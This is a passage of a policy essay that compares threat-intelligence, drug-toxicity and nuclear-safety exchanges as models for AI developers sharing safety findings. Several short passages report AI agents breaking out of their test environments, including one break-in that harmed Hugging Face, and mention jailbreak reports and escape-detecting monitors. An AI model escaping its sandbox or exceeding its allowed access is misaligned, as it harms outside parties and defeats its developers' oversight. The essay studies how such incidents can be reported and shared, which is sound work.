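Removing detail is often right. The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), an exchange among rival security companies, discourages its members from sharing details about victims. SOCRadar, a member, says it must also leave out personal information. Jenkins (2022), the Alliance's chief analytic officer, gave further reasons why members hold data back in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice*. Some customers forbid their security company to share malware found on their networks, and some members share an indicator only after seeing it at several customers, so that it cannot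 point to one of them. Jenkins acknowledges in his slides that "No CTA member shares everything they have".

Preventing misuse is another good reason. Criminals could have exploited the software flaw that let OpenAI's agents out if it had been published before the software's maker fixed it. A report on how to talk a model into helping with a weapon is dangerous as long as the method works.

An exchange therefore can't treat every missing detail as cheating. A fairer test is whether the recipient can still act on what is left. Contributors can usually remove the victim's identity as long as they keep the description of how the attack worked. *Sharing Is Caring*, a review of about a million feeds from the open sharing platform MISP, aims to show that simple edits like this could address much of the concern about confidentiality.

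### How the Alliance's rules changed

Four security vendors, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec, founded the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014. According to Palo Alto Networks' *CryptoWall 3, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Future of Information Sharing*, the original charter required each member to share 1,000 unique malware samples a day. Security experts estimated that attackers were producing about a million a day, so each member's quota was about 0.1% of the daily supply. When the founders' chief executives met in June 2015, they recognised that this was not very significant.

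They commissioned a 90-day trial in which the members' analysts pooled what they knew about CryptoWall 3, a campaign in which criminals encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. Each founding member knew something the others did not, and together they identified 839 web addresses the criminals used to control the malware.

The trial also persuaded Palo Alto Networks that counting indicators was the wrong way to measure a contribution. One partner might supply 100 indicators too common for analysts to tie to any campaign, while another supplied the single indicator that identified a whole campaign.

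The Alliance became a non-profit company in 2017 and introduced a new sharing platform. The Cyber Threat Alliance (2017) announced that members would have to meet a daily minimum and that the platform would reward unique information and context. The Alliance's president, Michael Daniel, explained the scoring in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). A member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An indicator new to the platform earned 5 points, and each piece of context, such as the hacker group thought to be responsible or the industry it was targeting, earned 10.

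| What the member submits | Points for each | Number needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| A new indicator without context | 5 | 2,000 |
| A new indicator with one piece of context | 15 | 667 |
| A new indicator with four pieces of context | 45 | 223 |

The novelty rule also rewards speed, because an indicator is new to the platform only once. Jenkins confirms in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that the algorithm favours timely submissions, and adds that every contribution carries the name of the member that sent it. Unlike ORX, which conceals its contributors, the Alliance wants members to stand by their data.

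The Alliance later changed the daily minimum to a weekly one, which presumably helps smaller companies that have quiet days. It also seems to have dropped a 2017 plan to give members more access the more they contributed, judged by both value and volume. By 2022, according to Jenkins, any member above the threshold could see all the shared data. That is simpler to run, but a company that earns ten times the minimum receives no more than one that barely exceeds it.

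A member that stays below the minimum can lose its access and eventually its membership. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* says that a company that does not contribute cannot remain. But when the Alliance had 26 members, Daniel said in SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar* that it had never had to expel a member for freeloading or reject an applicant for failing to meet its criteria.

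That record could mean that the threat works or that the daily minimum is low, and there is some evidence that it is low. When the Cyber Threat Alliance announced two new members in October 2017, both had already passed the minimum. A company that collects threat data from thousands of customers can connect its feed and qualify almost immediately.

### How a member could game the score

Members can easily earn points for novelty. Changing a single byte of a malicious file gives it a new fingerprint, so a member can turn one file into as many "new" indicators as it likes. Attackers constantly make such changes to evade antivirus software, so even an honest member's feed will contain many files that are new only in this sense.

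Members can also pad the context they submit. A script can attach a country and a file type to every indicator, and under the 2017 values those two labels would earn four times as many points as the indicator. A guess about which hackers were responsible would earn the same 10 points as an attribution based on a month of investigation. Jenkins reported that adding context can slow sharing and that members' automated systems often don't use it, so the scoring may have given the most points to the information that recipients used least.

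The points also did not solve the problem from the CryptoWall trial. If the 100 common indicators were all new to the platform, they would earn 500 points without any context, while the one indicator that identified the campaign would earn 35 with three pieces of context.

Alliance members have little reason to cheat because they lose almost nothing by contributing honestly. In *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), a Palo Alto Networks podcast, Daniel argued that virtually no security company makes its money from indicators. Companies compete on what they do with the data, so sharing it leaves that advantage intact, and inventing 2,000 indicators might be more trouble than sending real ones. An AI developer whose report could end up in a lawsuit has a much stronger motive to send something empty, so the Alliance's good record is weak evidence that its scoring would work among AI developers.

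### How much shared threat data is new, accurate and prompt

Studies of threat data suggest that novelty is a poor guide to quality. Bouwman and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the indicators that two leading vendors sell. The two feeds shared almost no indicators, and neither overlapped much with four large free feeds. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the overlap averaged only 2.5% to 4.0%.

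If those two vendors pooled their feeds, well over 90% of what each supplied about these groups would be new to the other. That is a strong argument for an exchange, since each company sees so little alone. But almost any indicator would then pass a novelty test, even if it were out of date or wrong. The low overlap also makes errors harder to catch. PayNet can compare one lender's record of a borrower with another's, but a security company often has no second record to compare.

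Bouwman and colleagues found that when an indicator did appear in both feeds, the slower vendor listed it about a month after the faster one, on average. The vendors were selling separate products, so neither was withholding data from a partner, but the gap shows how much warning a prompt exchange could give. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared a broader range of public and commercial sources and also found serious limits in coverage and accuracy.

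Exchanges that people join to help each other also produce many duplicates. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a community that formed during the Covid-19 pandemic to share the web domains that criminals were using. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on its blocklist by the time the community listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to Covid-19. The community added most where the threat was new and its members had a particular subject to look for, which is some reason for an exchange to ask for findings on a specific problem.

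More recent figures are available for the Real-Time Threat List, an exchange with a quota. It receives about 18,500 new samples a week, roughly what 13 members would send if each met the quota exactly. AMTSO says that about 90% of the samples are verifiably malicious and that about 30% appear on its list before any other source has them. So the quota has not filled the list with junk, but other sources already had most of the samples. AMTSO also contacts contributors that send low-value samples, and a scoring formula can't replace that contact.

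### Letting the recipients judge

An exchange could ask recipients how useful each contribution was. They would have recognised the value of the one indicator that identified the CryptoWall campaign, even if it earned few points.

Recipients have their own biases, though. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat data and found that they judged it mostly by informal rules of thumb. Poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected, because they cared more about saving their analysts' time than about detecting every threat. People like these would rate short, tidy reports above a messy one about an unfamiliar danger.

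Rivals can also rate dishonestly. Suppose four members of a club of five think the fifth member's finding deserves 8 out of 10, but one of them gives it 0 to damage a competitor. The average falls to 6. The exchange could use the median instead, which stays at 8, but if two of the four cheat, the median falls to 4. Members could also agree to give each other's reports high scores. A few dishonest scores would hardly matter among hundreds, but a club of AI developers will never have that many raters.

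A central scorer avoids this problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA attaches its own opinion to each indicator that participants submit to its Automated Indicator Sharing programme. CISA publishes its method in *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* so that other organisations can decide whether to use it. This also lets contributors see exactly what earns a good score.

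Asking recipients later what they did with a finding may work better. OpenAI's July statement would have counted as one item and was too short to impress a panel of readers, yet it prompted Anthropic's search. A change in a test or safeguard is harder to fake than a rating, although a recipient may not want to admit that it had the same fault.

### Deadlines and the date of discovery

A deadline discourages late contributions only if somebody can tell when the period began. The Alliance's early sharing programme uses the publication date. Members share research papers and blog posts with each other before publishing them, usually by 24 to 72 hours. Everyone can see when a post goes public, so a member that shares it afterwards is clearly late. Jenkins counted more than 215 reports shared in advance since May 2018.

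The notice matters because attackers read the posts too. Michael Sikorski, a Palo Alto Networks executive on the Alliance's board, said other attackers start copying a published attack within 48 to 72 hours. Early sharing gives rivals time to protect their customers first. The company that did the research still gets the publicity because its rivals keep quiet until it publishes.

An AI exchange could easily adopt that rule and require firms to tell members about a failure at least a few days before the press. The rule would not cover failures that a firm never publishes. For those, the deadline would have to run from the date of discovery, which only the firm knows. Under a 72-hour deadline, Anthropic might have been warned before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if OpenAI had treated its team's sighting of a message board in late May as already reportable.

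### When a club receives only a few findings a year

In a points system, one mistaken score matters little when each member sends thousands of indicators. In the earlier club of five firms, however, one unfair score could decide whether firm D kept its access. A quota of two findings a year would force D and E, which had one finding between them, to pad their reports or leave.

A club like that would do better to replace the quota with a regular return from every member, even if the return is only a signed statement that there is nothing to report. British credit bureaus accept empty returns on similar terms from lenders with no defaults. Reviewers could then check whether each report explained what failed, under what conditions, how the firm noticed and what it changed. If a firm left out any of these for privacy or security, it would have to say why, and an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality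 could see the original.

A report that a search found nothing can be among the most useful contributions. When the WannaCry malware spread in 2017, security companies assumed that it was arriving by email and searched for the messages. The Alliance got about a dozen members to compare notes, and none of them had found any. They began looking elsewhere, and WannaCry turned out to be spreading through a flaw in Windows networking. Daniel estimates that comparing notes saved 24 to 72 hours. Reporting an empty search would have earned no points under the 2017 rules. Members did it because somebody asked, and because they trusted each other enough to admit that they were puzzled.

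The Alliance regularly reviews the quality of the data its members send, but those reviews cannot show what a member left out. An outside audit of a developer's records could find such omissions, though random checks would work poorly. An auditor who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the three break-ins, and reading 10,000 would have raised the chance only to about 20%.

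Anthropic searched the whole collection instead, and an exchange could use the same method. When one member reported a new kind of failure, every member would run an agreed search over its own records and report the result, even if it was zero. Members would not have to show their logs to rivals, and an auditor could repeat the search at one firm to check its result. A firm could still delete records or keep some tests out of the search. Someone would also have to report the failure before the others knew what to search for.

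## Drug companies pooling animal toxicity data

Drug companies have pooled the results of tests in which candidate drugs harmed animals. These results stay useful much longer than a warning about a hacker's server, which may be worthless within a month.

A company must test a new compound on animals before giving it to people. In a typical preclinical toxicity study, groups of rats receive different daily doses for up to four weeks, while a control group receives none. Staff weigh the animals, test their blood and later examine their organs under a microscope. About 35% of drug development projects fail because of toxicity found at this stage, according to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases and colleagues, 2012).

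Drug companies rarely publish their animal toxicity studies. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons. A company may still be working on related compounds after one has failed, and journals have little interest in routine toxicology reports. Most of the reports sat in company archives on paper or as scans. None of the 13 companies in the first large pooling project could tell from its own records which kind of liver damage was most common in its rats.

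### Why another company's old compound is useful

Briggs and Barber describe a team testing two compounds aimed at a receptor for prostaglandin E, a hormone-like substance. Both compounds lowered red blood cell counts and raised platelet counts in rats. Both also contained a benzoic acid group, and the chemists wanted to know whether removing it would prevent these changes.

The team searched the companies' pooled data and found that 18% of compounds with a benzoic acid group had caused changes in the blood, compared with 26% of all compounds. This gave no reason to blame the group, although only about a dozen compounds contained it. The team then searched for the same combination of blood changes and found 20 compounds. Two of them resembled the team's own compound and blocked a related receptor, and the effect had appeared in dogs as well as rats. The team could therefore conclude, without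 testing another animal, that the likely cause was the drug's action on its target and that replacing the benzoic acid group would probably not prevent the blood changes.

Before they pooled their data, drug companies used to make competitors' compounds just to compare the toxicity with that of their own, according to the University of Vienna's *eTOX*.

### How eTOX separated results from structures

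The 13 companies began pooling their reports in 2010, in a project called eTOX. It was part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry's federation. The project had €18.7 million in funding over seven years. The companies ranged from very large ones such as Pfizer and Novartis to much smaller ones such as Esteve and Lundbeck.

Each company chose which reports to release and put them through its own legal clearance. It then extracted the results or paid a contractor to do so, checked them, and uploaded them to Lhasa Limited, a not-for-profit organisation. Lhasa acted as the "honest broker", a neutral host that stores rivals' data and controls who can see them. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) lists four classes of data.

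| Class | Who could see the toxicity results | Who could see the chemical structure |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, on request | Anyone, on request |
| Non-confidential | All project members | All project members |
| Confidential | All project members | The owner, Lhasa, and model builders who signed a secrecy agreement |
| Private | The owner | The owner |

The other companies could see the animal toxicity results for a confidential compound but not its structure, and they promised not to try to work it out. In August 2014, 515 of the 1,403 substances in the database (37%) were confidential.

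When the project began, the companies counted roughly 10,736 eligible reports but expected to share only about a fifth of the data in full. Sharing started slowly. By early 2012 the database held 15 reports, and at the end of that year about half the companies had yet to contribute any. The final total was 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, according to Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues (2021), in *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management*. That is about €2,300 of funding per study, though the money also paid for software and prediction models.

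Each company had to report its progress monthly, which exposed delays, but Cases and colleagues mention no minimum contribution. The published totals combine all the companies' studies, so readers cannot tell whether a few companies supplied most of them.

The companies contributed unequally to making the data usable. They used different words for the same injury, so the project had to reduce more than 80,000 terms to fewer than 7,000. Novartis led this work and built the software for it because it had already started to organise its own terms. This fits Olson's account of why large members contribute.

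The pool made some questions easy to answer for the first time. Briggs and Barber's team checked how well blood tests predicted liver changes in the animals. A raised level of the enzyme ALT identified about 40% of the compounds that affected the liver. Counting a compound as suspect if ALT or a second enzyme had changed increased this to 48%.

Predicting the toxicity of new compounds was harder. In 2014 the project had 74 prediction models, but none used the companies' reports yet, partly because the studies differed in dose, species and method. The project eventually built more than 200 models.

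### What DataCelerate asks of its members

BioCelerate, a subsidiary of the drug industry group TransCelerate, opened a similar exchange in 2018 on a platform called DataCelerate. *DataCelerate Harmonizes Data, Unifies Companies During Drug Development* (Ross, 2018) reports that five companies were using it that summer. Only member companies have access, and they can see results for individual animals, whereas eTOX shared only summaries for each group. The software automatically removes identifying details from structured data.

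TransCelerate's *What Is DataCelerate®?* describes uploading data as voluntary and gives no minimum. In 2018 members were changing their agreement to allow, but not require, companies to include chemical structures. Mike Graziano of Bristol Myers Squibb, who led the project, told Ross that the platform's value would depend on how much data companies contributed. He also admitted that years earlier "I didn't want to share what I had learned".

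TransCelerate (2021) gives two examples of how members used the data. Shionogi found two studies of compounds aimed at an enzyme it was interested in and compared them with its own data. All four studies showed damage to the adrenal glands, which suggested that any drug aimed at this enzyme might cause it. Bristol Myers Squibb used six studies to compare its compound with another company's compound for the same target. The two compounds affected similar organs, and the team became more confident that patients might tolerate its drug.

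The platform's owner chose these success stories, and each rests on a handful of studies. They still show how little data a company may need, since two outside studies gave Shionogi a warning it could not have got from its own archive.

They also show that the questions members can answer depend on which details are hidden. Shionogi searched by the drug's target, which eTOX concealed for confidential compounds. The team with the prostaglandin compounds needed chemical structures, which DataCelerate's members may leave out.

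### Donated studies that nobody else could read

eTOX's successor, eTRANSAFE, ran from 2017 to 2023 and also had 13 companies. Its budget was €40 million, half from the European Union, according to Biotech Spain's *Culmination of the eTRANSAFE project*. Companies donated studies faster than they did for eTOX, but about halfway through, they had classified 91% of the donated data as unshareable even with other members. Pognan and colleagues considered legal barriers the biggest obstacle.

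If a give-to-get rule had counted donated studies, a company could have met it with files that no rival could open. Such donations still had some use, because a company may relax its restrictions as a compound becomes less sensitive, and the host can then release the study at once instead of asking someone to find it in an archive.

The project also developed a form of partial sharing, in which the owner releases the animal results but withholds the company's name and the compound's structure, target and intended use. A member that finds a rare injury in such a study can ask to discuss it with the owner in confidence.

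Results from control animals are even easier to share, because they reveal nothing about the drug. Five companies began pooling these results to create "virtual control groups", which could replace some of the untreated animals in new studies. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 5* estimates that this could reduce the number of test animals by up to 25%, which is the whole control group in a study with four equal groups. Companies still have to show regulators that a study with virtual controls detects the same harmful effects as one with live controls.

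Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *eTRANSAFE* that the companies had shared almost 10,000 studies by the end of the project. That figure does not separate the studies that members could read in full from those with the compound hidden. Most of the companies adopted the project's tools.

The project's policy team recognised that companies have an incentive to withhold data. In *eTRANSAFE*, Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) call this a prisoner's dilemma, because a company's risk grows with the amount of data it shares. They recommend that senior managers agree on common release criteria in advance, so that lawyers do not have to approve each item.

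### MELLODDY and training a model without exchanging data

Drug companies call projects like these precompetitive, meaning that rivals do the work jointly because they do not expect to compete on it. MELLODDY, another project of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, went further. Ten companies used data they *did* compete on, the results of laboratory tests showing how millions of molecules behave. They trained a joint prediction model without showing one another the data, a method known as federated learning. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe how it worked:

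1. Each company used the same software to turn its molecules into strings of ones and zeros that record their chemical features. It removed the names of the tests.
2. Each company trained a copy of the same model on its own data. The model had a shared "trunk", which learned a general description of molecules, and a private "head", which used that description to predict the results of the company's own tests.
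3. After each small batch of data, each company calculated how the trunk should change and sent the changes to a server in a disguised form.
4. The server added up the ten sets of changes and updated the trunk for everyone. The heads stayed private.

In a simplified example of the disguise, one company wants to change a number in the trunk by 4 and another wants to change it by 7. They secretly agree on a random number, say 100, which the first company adds to its change and the second subtracts from its own. The server receives 104 and −93, and can add them to get the correct total of 11 without learning either company's change.

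The disguise matters because the changes leak information. An attacker who saw one company's undisguised changes could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether the company had used a particular molecule. Once the server has added up all ten sets, a participant may still discover that some company used the molecule, but not which one. This protection weakens if companies join or leave during training, as anonymity does in a shared loss database, and it would fail completely with only two participants.

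Oldenhof and colleagues argue that companies had little reason to sabotage the model, because false data could harm the saboteur's own predictions most. A company could still free-ride by contributing only some of its data, receiving the shared trunk, and then training its private head on the rest. It would probably lose some accuracy, because the trunk would have learned less about its kind of molecule.

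### How much the joint model improved predictions

The companies trained the model on more than 2.6 billion results, covering over 21 million molecules and 40,000 tests. All ten gained, according to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), but the average gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that joint training closed, on average, 4% of the gap to a perfect score for models that sort molecules into active and inactive, and 2% for models that predict a quantity. A company whose own sorting model scored 0.70 out of 1 would therefore reach about 0.71 with joint training.

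The joint model also made confident predictions about more molecules. The typical increase was 12% according to that review, but 5.5% according to *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a scientist who took part in early discussions about the project. The blogger pointed out that 5.5% of a million molecules is still 55,000 that a company can sort with more confidence, though most of the new predictions were that a molecule would do nothing.

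Gains were much larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug. Adding data kept improving the model, but by less each time.

Some companies have since made joint training a condition of access to their models. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab if they let Lilly train the models on their data. This is a give-to-get rule, but contributors never hand over their records.

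### Why pooling succeeded

One explanation for the pooling is that old toxicity data have little commercial value. Sanz and colleagues write that drug companies do not compete mainly on safety, but before eTOX the companies had treated the same data as a competitive asset. Some of the data still have competitive value, because a company may revive an abandoned compound for another disease. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that companies are often unwilling to share even failed compounds. The age of the data seems to have made sharing easier mainly when companies could also hide the compounds' chemical structures.

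Having a shared regulator made pooling easier. Companies already had to carry out animal studies under international guidelines, so pooling required no new experiments and the results were roughly comparable. Since December 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also required companies to submit study data in a standard format called SEND. Companies in eTRANSAFE could therefore extract many results electronically, while those in eTOX had to copy them from old reports. But eTOX managed without the format, and according to *sendigR*, companies still apply it inconsistently.

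Public money probably mattered most at the start, when someone had to pay for years of data entry before the database was useful. BioCelerate set up its exchange outside the European programme, but by then SEND had made this work cheaper.

The companies were not especially similar in size, but several were large, so the pool did not depend on a single contributor. That probably helped more than similarity in size would have. The companies could also wait for data. Half of them supplied nothing for almost the first three years, and a group that needed every member's data within weeks would not have survived that.

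### Why AI findings do not fit the same pattern

Drug companies can share studies more easily as time passes because the studies become less sensitive but remain useful. Suppose a study is always worth 4 to rivals, and disclosing it costs its owner 8 at first, with that cost halving every two years. After four years the cost is 2, so sharing does more good than harm.

Suppose an AI finding starts with the same values, but both halve every six months because developers keep replacing their models. After a year, the finding is worth 1 to rivals, and its developer would lose 2 by disclosing it. The loss is always twice the benefit, so waiting never makes sharing worthwhile. An AI exchange would have to reduce the loss from disclosing fresh findings, for example by separating the safety lesson from commercially valuable detail.

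Some AI findings remain relevant longer than others. A trick that makes one model misbehave may not work on the developer's next model, but the discovery that agents will break out of a test when they cannot solve its tasks may apply to many later models. An archive of such lasting lessons could be useful, but it would not replace a quick warning. At eTOX's pace, some developers might not report a July 2026 break-in until the middle of 2029.

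Legal exposure differs too. Most compounds in eTOX never became approved drugs, so their failures in animals gave few patients a reason to sue. Some drug companies regarded data on marketed drugs as the most sensitive, perhaps partly because of the risk of lawsuits. The Hugging Face break-in had an outside victim and led to a lawsuit within months.

AI developers also lack a common format like SEND for their test records, and they do not all run the same tests. Governments could pay for a neutral host and for standardising records, as the European Union did, but they could not as easily supply a dozen large contributors.

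Developers might build better monitoring software by jointly training a shared detector, each using its own agents' records. No company would have to hand over its records, but joint training needs many examples. MELLODDY had billions of test results, while Anthropic's searches found only four serious break-ins. A detector trained on so few cases might miss the next kind of escape, and the other developers would not learn from it how the earlier break-ins happened.

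## Nuclear operators and the threat of expulsion

An American nuclear utility that withholds safety information, or ignores what others have learned, can lose its membership of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and may then struggle to get insurance. The drug companies in eTOX faced no stated penalty for holding studies back. The nuclear industry founded INPO in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO wrote a chapter about its own work for the *United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to that chapter, every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to INPO. It has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million a year, mainly from dues based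 on how many sites and reactors each member has.

Utilities had a strong reason to care about each other's safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes a surprisingly successful system of self-regulation that grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. The blogger Devanney adds that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect made the plants each other's insurers.

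Utilities also lost little by sharing. Most sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers, so a utility could tell others about a faulty valve without losing business. Some now compete in certain areas, but they still share safety information while keeping data about power markets private. Nuclear operators therefore had a large safety spillover and a low disclosure cost, the combination that makes an exchange easiest.

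### What members report and how INPO checks

Members send INPO operating data every month and report each significant event. For the most urgent events, a first report is due within six business days. Reports on other events are due within 30 or 90 days. These deadlines run from the day the utility discovers the problem.

INPO analyses the reports and warns the other members. Its two highest levels of warning contain recommendations that every member must follow, and inspectors later check whether each plant has done so. In the banking and cybersecurity exchanges, by contrast, members can usually ignore a warning. INPO members also promise not to use the information for competitive advantage and to avoid bringing INPO documents into lawsuits, although that promise cannot bind a court.

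About every two years, each plant receives either a full review by a team of 18 to 25 experts or a smaller visit. The inspectors, many of whom work for other utilities, watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive.

A poor performer then faces pressure from several directions:

- **Other chief executives:** INPO's board consists mostly of the heads of member utilities. An uncooperative utility may have to appear before them, and INPO can also go to the utility's own board.
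- **The insurer:** INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own collectively. The results affect what members pay.
- **The regulator:** If INPO finds a violation of federal rules and the utility does not report it, INPO makes sure that the NRC hears about it.
- **Suspension:** INPO can suspend a member that still does not respond.

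INPO wrote in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) that it had never needed to suspend anyone. Its more recent account of past disputes mentions talks with chief executives and boards, but no suspensions.

Plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO cannot claim all the credit, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout and every utility joined INPO, which left no comparison group. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

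### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board, recounting more than three years of warnings. The letter is in the NRC's files because Austin, one of the company's top executives, forwarded it there (Austin, 1988).

| Date | What happened |
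|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and raised it with the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO inspected the plant earlier than usual and gave it the lowest score, 5 |
| April 1986 | Pate met the two top executives privately |
| October 1986 | INPO inspected again and raised the score to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on duty |
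| August 1987 | Pate briefed the board's committee |
| September 1987 | INPO lowered the score to 5 again |

The inspectors had noticed poor attitudes among the operators, but six engineers from General Electric exposed the sleeping. The company had hired them in late 1986 to help make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC.

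Even after the shutdown, the company gave INPO a milder account than its own investigation supported. It let one INPO manager read the interview records at its headquarters only after Pate insisted. In the records, about seven inches of paper, witnesses described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate complained that the company had punished people at the plant but nobody at headquarters. He asked it to show his letter to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's co-owners, who were all INPO members. Austin replied to the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility and was looking for an outsider to lead the company's nuclear operations. The plant got permission to restart in 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million,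 including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

INPO's inspections caught the decline early, 27 months before the shutdown. Neither INPO's private pressure nor an NRC penalty of $200,000 in June 1986 fixed the problem in that time. The company had also agreed in 1984 to let the insurer see INPO's reports, but any action the insurer took was not enough either. The company made larger changes only when its plant was idle and it needed the NRC's permission to restart.

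This makes the regulator central to INPO's success. Critics have long worried that the NRC relies on INPO too much. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The concern has returned because NRC chair Ho Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. If INPO's private warnings work because utilities fear the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken INPO too.

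### When expulsion deters a member

Suppose a member receives findings worth *V* a year and bears a cost of *K* a year to disclose its own. Let δ be the weight it puts on next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 10 next year counts as 9 today.

A member that always shares gets *V* − *K* every year, which is worth (*V* − *K*)/(1 − δ) in total. A member that withholds everything gets the full *V* until the club catches and expels it after *L* years, and nothing afterwards. That is worth *V*(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good when

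*V* − *K* ≥ *V*(1 − δ^*L*), or more simply, δ^*L* ≥ *K*/*V*.

The table applies this to the earlier club of five firms, at a disclosure cost of 0.5 per finding. Firm E has no findings to withhold.

| Firm | Yearly cost of sharing (*K*) | Yearly value received (*V*) | Lowest δ that deters if caught after 1 year | Lowest δ that deters if caught after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
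| B | 3 | 14 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| C | 1.5 | 17 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.5 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The largest contributor is the hardest to deter from withholding, because it saves the most by doing so and receives the least from the others. If the disclosure cost rises to 1.2, *K*/*V* for firm A is also 1.2, and no threat of expulsion can make it share, however patient it is.

A firm's δ depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks the club is to survive. Suppose firm A discounts next year's gains by 5% and also sees a 15% chance each year that the club will break up. Its δ is then 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. That is enough to keep it from cheating if the club detects cheating within a year, but not if detection takes four years. AI developers may have a low δ, since a firm racing to release the next model might care much more about this year than about the year after next.

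Fast detection is therefore valuable, and INPO's monthly data and regular inspections help provide it. But *L* counts the years until the member loses access, so if the club notices withholding and never acts on it, *L* is infinite and the threat has no effect.

### When the threat is credible

Members can credibly threaten to expel a firm that shares nothing, because they would lose no findings by doing so. The threat is less credible against a large firm that shares half of what it should. Suppose firm A discloses 5 of its 10 findings each year. If the club expels it, each of the other four firms loses 5 findings a year.

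The club might accept that loss to stop the others from copying A. But the worst outcome of letting A stay is that every other member starts to withhold half its findings too. The table compares what each firm would net per year, again at a disclosure cost of 0.5.

| Firm | The club expels A and the rest share everything | A stays and everyone shares half |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 5.5 |
| C | 5.5 | 7.75 |
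| D | 8.5 | 9.25 |
| E | 10 | 10 |

Expelling A benefits no firm, even in this worst case, and it harms B, C and D. Firm A can work this out too, so it has little reason to fear expulsion as long as it keeps giving half.

Safety spillovers weaken the threat of expulsion further, because they shrink when the club excludes anyone. Suppose each finding that reaches A makes it safer, which is worth 0.1 to every other firm. If the club expels A, each of the others then loses another 1 a year, even if A had been sharing nothing.

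Nuclear power partly avoids the problem of an expelled member continuing to operate with less safety information. INPO wrote in 2007 that suspension would have a significant impact on a utility's continued operation, and if a plant had to close, it could no longer melt down during normal operation. An AI developer expelled from a club could keep training and selling its models while knowing less about how they fail.

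### Expulsion in the laboratory

People sometimes expel free-riders even when they lose money by doing so. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, tested this with 128 students at Brown University, in groups of 16. Each student received 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 rounds and could keep them or put them into a common fund. Every dollar in the fund paid 20 cents to each of the 16 members, so the group received $3.20 but the contributor got only 20 cents back.

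Half the students first played without expulsion. They contributed 67% of their money in the first round, 31% in the third and 8% in the last. The same students then played a version in which a vote by half the group could expel a member. An expelled student moved to another group, with only 5 dollars a round. Contributions started at 83% and reached 98% by round 12, and groups expelled an average of 4.5 members each.

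The other students played the expulsion game twice. In their second game, every remaining member contributed everything from round 10 to round 13, and groups expelled an average of only 1.25 members. Average earnings were higher with expulsion, even counting the expelled students.

Each successful vote cost the voter about one real cent, and the group lost the expelled member's future contributions. Expelled students had typically put in about 6 of their 10 dollars, which would have been worth 1.20 a round to each member if they had continued. Players who cared only about money, and knew that the others did too, would therefore never have voted to expel anyone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that annoyance at free-riders made the threat of expulsion credible.

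Companies may behave differently from the students. A student who voted out a half-hearted member lost only a small part of the group's income, but a club that expelled firm A would lose the source of half its findings. The students also saw everyone's exact contributions after each round, so no one could free-ride unnoticed.

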